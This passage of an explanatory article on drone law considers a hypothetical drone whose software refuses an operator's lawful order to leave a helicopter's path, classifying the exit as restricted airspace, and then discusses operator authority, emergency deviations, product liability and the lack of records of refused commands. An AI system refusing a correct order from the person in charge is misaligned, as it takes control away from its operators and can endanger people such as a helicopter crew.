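Now suppose the operator orders the drone away from the helicopter. The drone stays because its software classifies the only exit as restricted airspace, and the helicopter hits it.

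The operator gave the right order and the drone overrode it. Under Part 107, the operator still has final authority and must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules. An operator who knowingly flew a drone that could override such an order might have broken that requirement. If the manufacturer had never disclosed that the drone could do this, blaming the operator would make little sense.

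Pilots may also break some rules to deal with an emergency. Part 107 gives remote pilots this power. Section 135.19 of *Title 14*, the US federal aviation code, gives a similar power to pilots and companies flying under the air-carrier rules, which cover many drone deliveries, but they must report any deviation within ten working days. A drone with a geofence that can't be overridden takes this power away from the person who legally holds it, so the operator should be able to override the geofence in an emergency, even if they can't override a lidar return from a cable.

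The law is much less clear about a drone that breaks a rule by itself. If the link fails and the software flies the drone across a restricted area to avoid a helicopter, no pilot has decided that there is an emergency. The company could argue that it made that decision in advance, when it approved the software. The emergency rules apply to people and companies, and don't specify whether a decision made months earlier counts.

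Part 107 also has no test for when software may refuse a lawful order. A court would probably have to decide whether the design was defective, which in the US is mainly a matter of state law. The manufacturer could argue that a drone that sometimes refuses correct orders is still safer than one that obeys every wrong order. That may be true on average, but refusing a correct order could still endanger a helicopter crew.

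New EU product liability rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If a defect in a drone helps cause a collision, the manufacturer is fully liable to anyone injured, even if someone else's mistake, such as a late order from the operator, also contributed. The victim still has to prove a defect, although courts can presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so national law continues to govern those claims.

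Courts have sometimes held people and companies responsible even when someone else made the last decision. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, over the conditions the controller was working in. Spanish courts held the makers of the TCAS equipment liable to some of the families, even though the Tupolev's crew hadn't followed the TCAS advisory. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted the only person prosecutors charged.

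All of these cases depended on recordings of what the crews said and what the equipment did. The FAA's summary of Part 108 lists records that companies would have to keep, such as each flight's path, purpose and assigned staff, and events they would have to report, including a loss of control. The FAA doesn't mention a record of commands that the drone refused or objections that a person overrode. Without one, investigators who found a drone wrecked beside a mast might have no way to tell whether anyone had ordered it there.
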